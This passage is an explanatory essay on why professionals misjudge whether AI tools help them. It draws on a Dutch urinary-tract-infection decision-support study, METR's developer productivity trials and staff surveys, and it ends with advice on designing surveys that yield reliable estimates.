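The opposite happened in the general practices that tried the Dutch infection software. In the survey, 66% of respondents were unsure whether it had improved patient outcomes and 46% were unsure whether it had improved care, although patient records suggested that it had.

In *Impact of a Machine Learning–Based Decision Support System for Urinary Tract Infections*, Herter, Khuc and colleagues (2022) counted a treatment as successful if the patient needed no further treatment for the infection within 28 days. They compared the practices that used the software with 29 similar practices that did not.

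| Successful treatments | Before the software | During the four months |
|---|---|---|
| 36 practices with the software | 75% | 80% |
| 29 control practices | 76% | 76% |

One sentence in the results mistakenly attributes the 80% to the control practices. Among patients who could be matched to a record of the software's use, 83% of treatments succeeded. By subtraction, the figure for all other patients in the practices using the software was about 79%, which is also higher than before. Some of these other patients had been treated with the software but could not be matched, so the figures do not show whether the software or greater attention to infections caused the improvement.

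This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial. The researchers matched practices only on their number of patients and the patients' average age, and doctors who knew they were being studied may have diagnosed more carefully. A patient who stayed ill but did not return counted as a success. The software was supposed to improve the choice of antibiotic, but the overall pattern of prescriptions barely changed. Among the matched patients, however, the share given nitrofurantoin, the guideline's usual first choice, fell from 59% to 53%. The researchers could not link the better outcomes to a change in prescribing. The company that built the software also took part in the study.

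Even if the whole improvement came from the software, its users were very unlikely to notice it, because they completed only about eight analyses each. Of eight patients, an average of 6 would recover at a success rate of 75% and 6.4 at a rate of 80%. If those rates are exactly right, a doctor who compares eight patients treated with the software with eight treated before will count more successes with the software only 48% of the time. The counts will be equal 23% of the time, and the software will have fewer successes the remaining 29%. Detecting a difference of this size reliably takes about 1,100 patients in each group.

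The most common answer, "unsure", was therefore sensible. Herter and colleagues similarly suggest that the users' uncertainty reflects how hard it is for a doctor to assess a tool's effect on care. A hospital would be wrong to read the 66% as a sign that the software had failed.

### Why users misjudge the benefit

Neither the developers nor the Dutch doctors could see what would have happened without the tool. If a task took 119 minutes with AI, a developer who believes that AI saved 20% of the time must think the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. The trial suggests it would have taken 100. Developers do each task only once, so they cannot discover the mistake from the work itself.

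People may also mistake less effort for less time. In recordings of 74 tasks, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% continued to use Cursor. Easier work may have been a real benefit for many of them, but they may report it as speed if they are asked only about time.

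Expectations seem to matter too. The developers predicted a time saving of 24% and, after dozens of hours of work, still reported one of 20%. They may have answered from their general opinion of AI, just as people asked how their attitude has changed often report their current attitude instead.

In medicine, the benefit often comes later or somewhere else. A patient whose infection clears up, for example, does not come back to report it. On the invented ward, if ten patients deteriorate each month and sixty nurses share the work, each nurse cares for one of them about every six months. If the score leads to timely calls for two more patients a month, each nurse will be involved in one of those calls about every two and a half years. But she will see every false alarm on her own shifts, so she may well underestimate the score's benefit.

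### Questions that reduce the error

The safest approach is to ask professionals for facts they can observe and leave the comparison to the researcher. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool shortens the writing of discharge letters can list the letters due that week and randomly choose which ones staff write with the tool. Staff record the minutes spent on each letter as they finish it. The developers' notes were accurate enough for this purpose, and the researcher can calculate the time saved without asking anyone to imagine how long a letter would have taken otherwise. The hospital must make the list before the random choice, and staff must write every letter on it, or the hospital will have the same problem as METR's second trial.

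Forecasts for individual tasks are also useful. The tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder than the others, so Becker and colleagues used the developers' own forecasts to adjust for difficulty, which reduced the estimated slowdown from 34% to 19%. Where no trial is possible, a survey can at least ask which tasks a tool helps with most, since the developers were better at comparing tasks than at estimating the total effect.

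An organisation that asks for an overall figure should define the quantity. In a poll, Anthropic's staff put the productivity gain from its model Mythos at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that well-informed employees who thought carefully about their overall speedup would probably say something closer to 1.5 times. That is one person's impression, but a gap between quick and considered answers would fit METR's findings on speed and value. METR (2026) also concluded that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

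Asking for the same quantity in several ways exposes careless answers. METR dropped ten of its 359 respondents for a pattern of problems, and the most common problem in the whole sample was reporting a split of working time that could not add up. Such checks miss errors that a person makes consistently. METR also asked what share of their salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median was 29%, but the answers varied enormously, and METR treats them as weak evidence. It suggests taking the tools away from some respondents, so that the answer has consequences.

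METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much staff gain from a tool, because their answers may be more grounded. This may help where they see the results of many people's work. But managers who chose the tool have a reason to think well of it, and outside expertise did not help in the first trial. Economists and machine learning experts made less accurate forecasts than the developers, even though they could earn money for accuracy.

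A questionnaire about outcomes should also let people say that they cannot tell, as most of the Dutch respondents did. If they had been forced to choose between yes and no, their guesses would have produced a percentage that looked like evidence. An organisation can also ask people what they based their answers on, and treat "I checked the records of my last fifty patients" differently from "it feels quicker".
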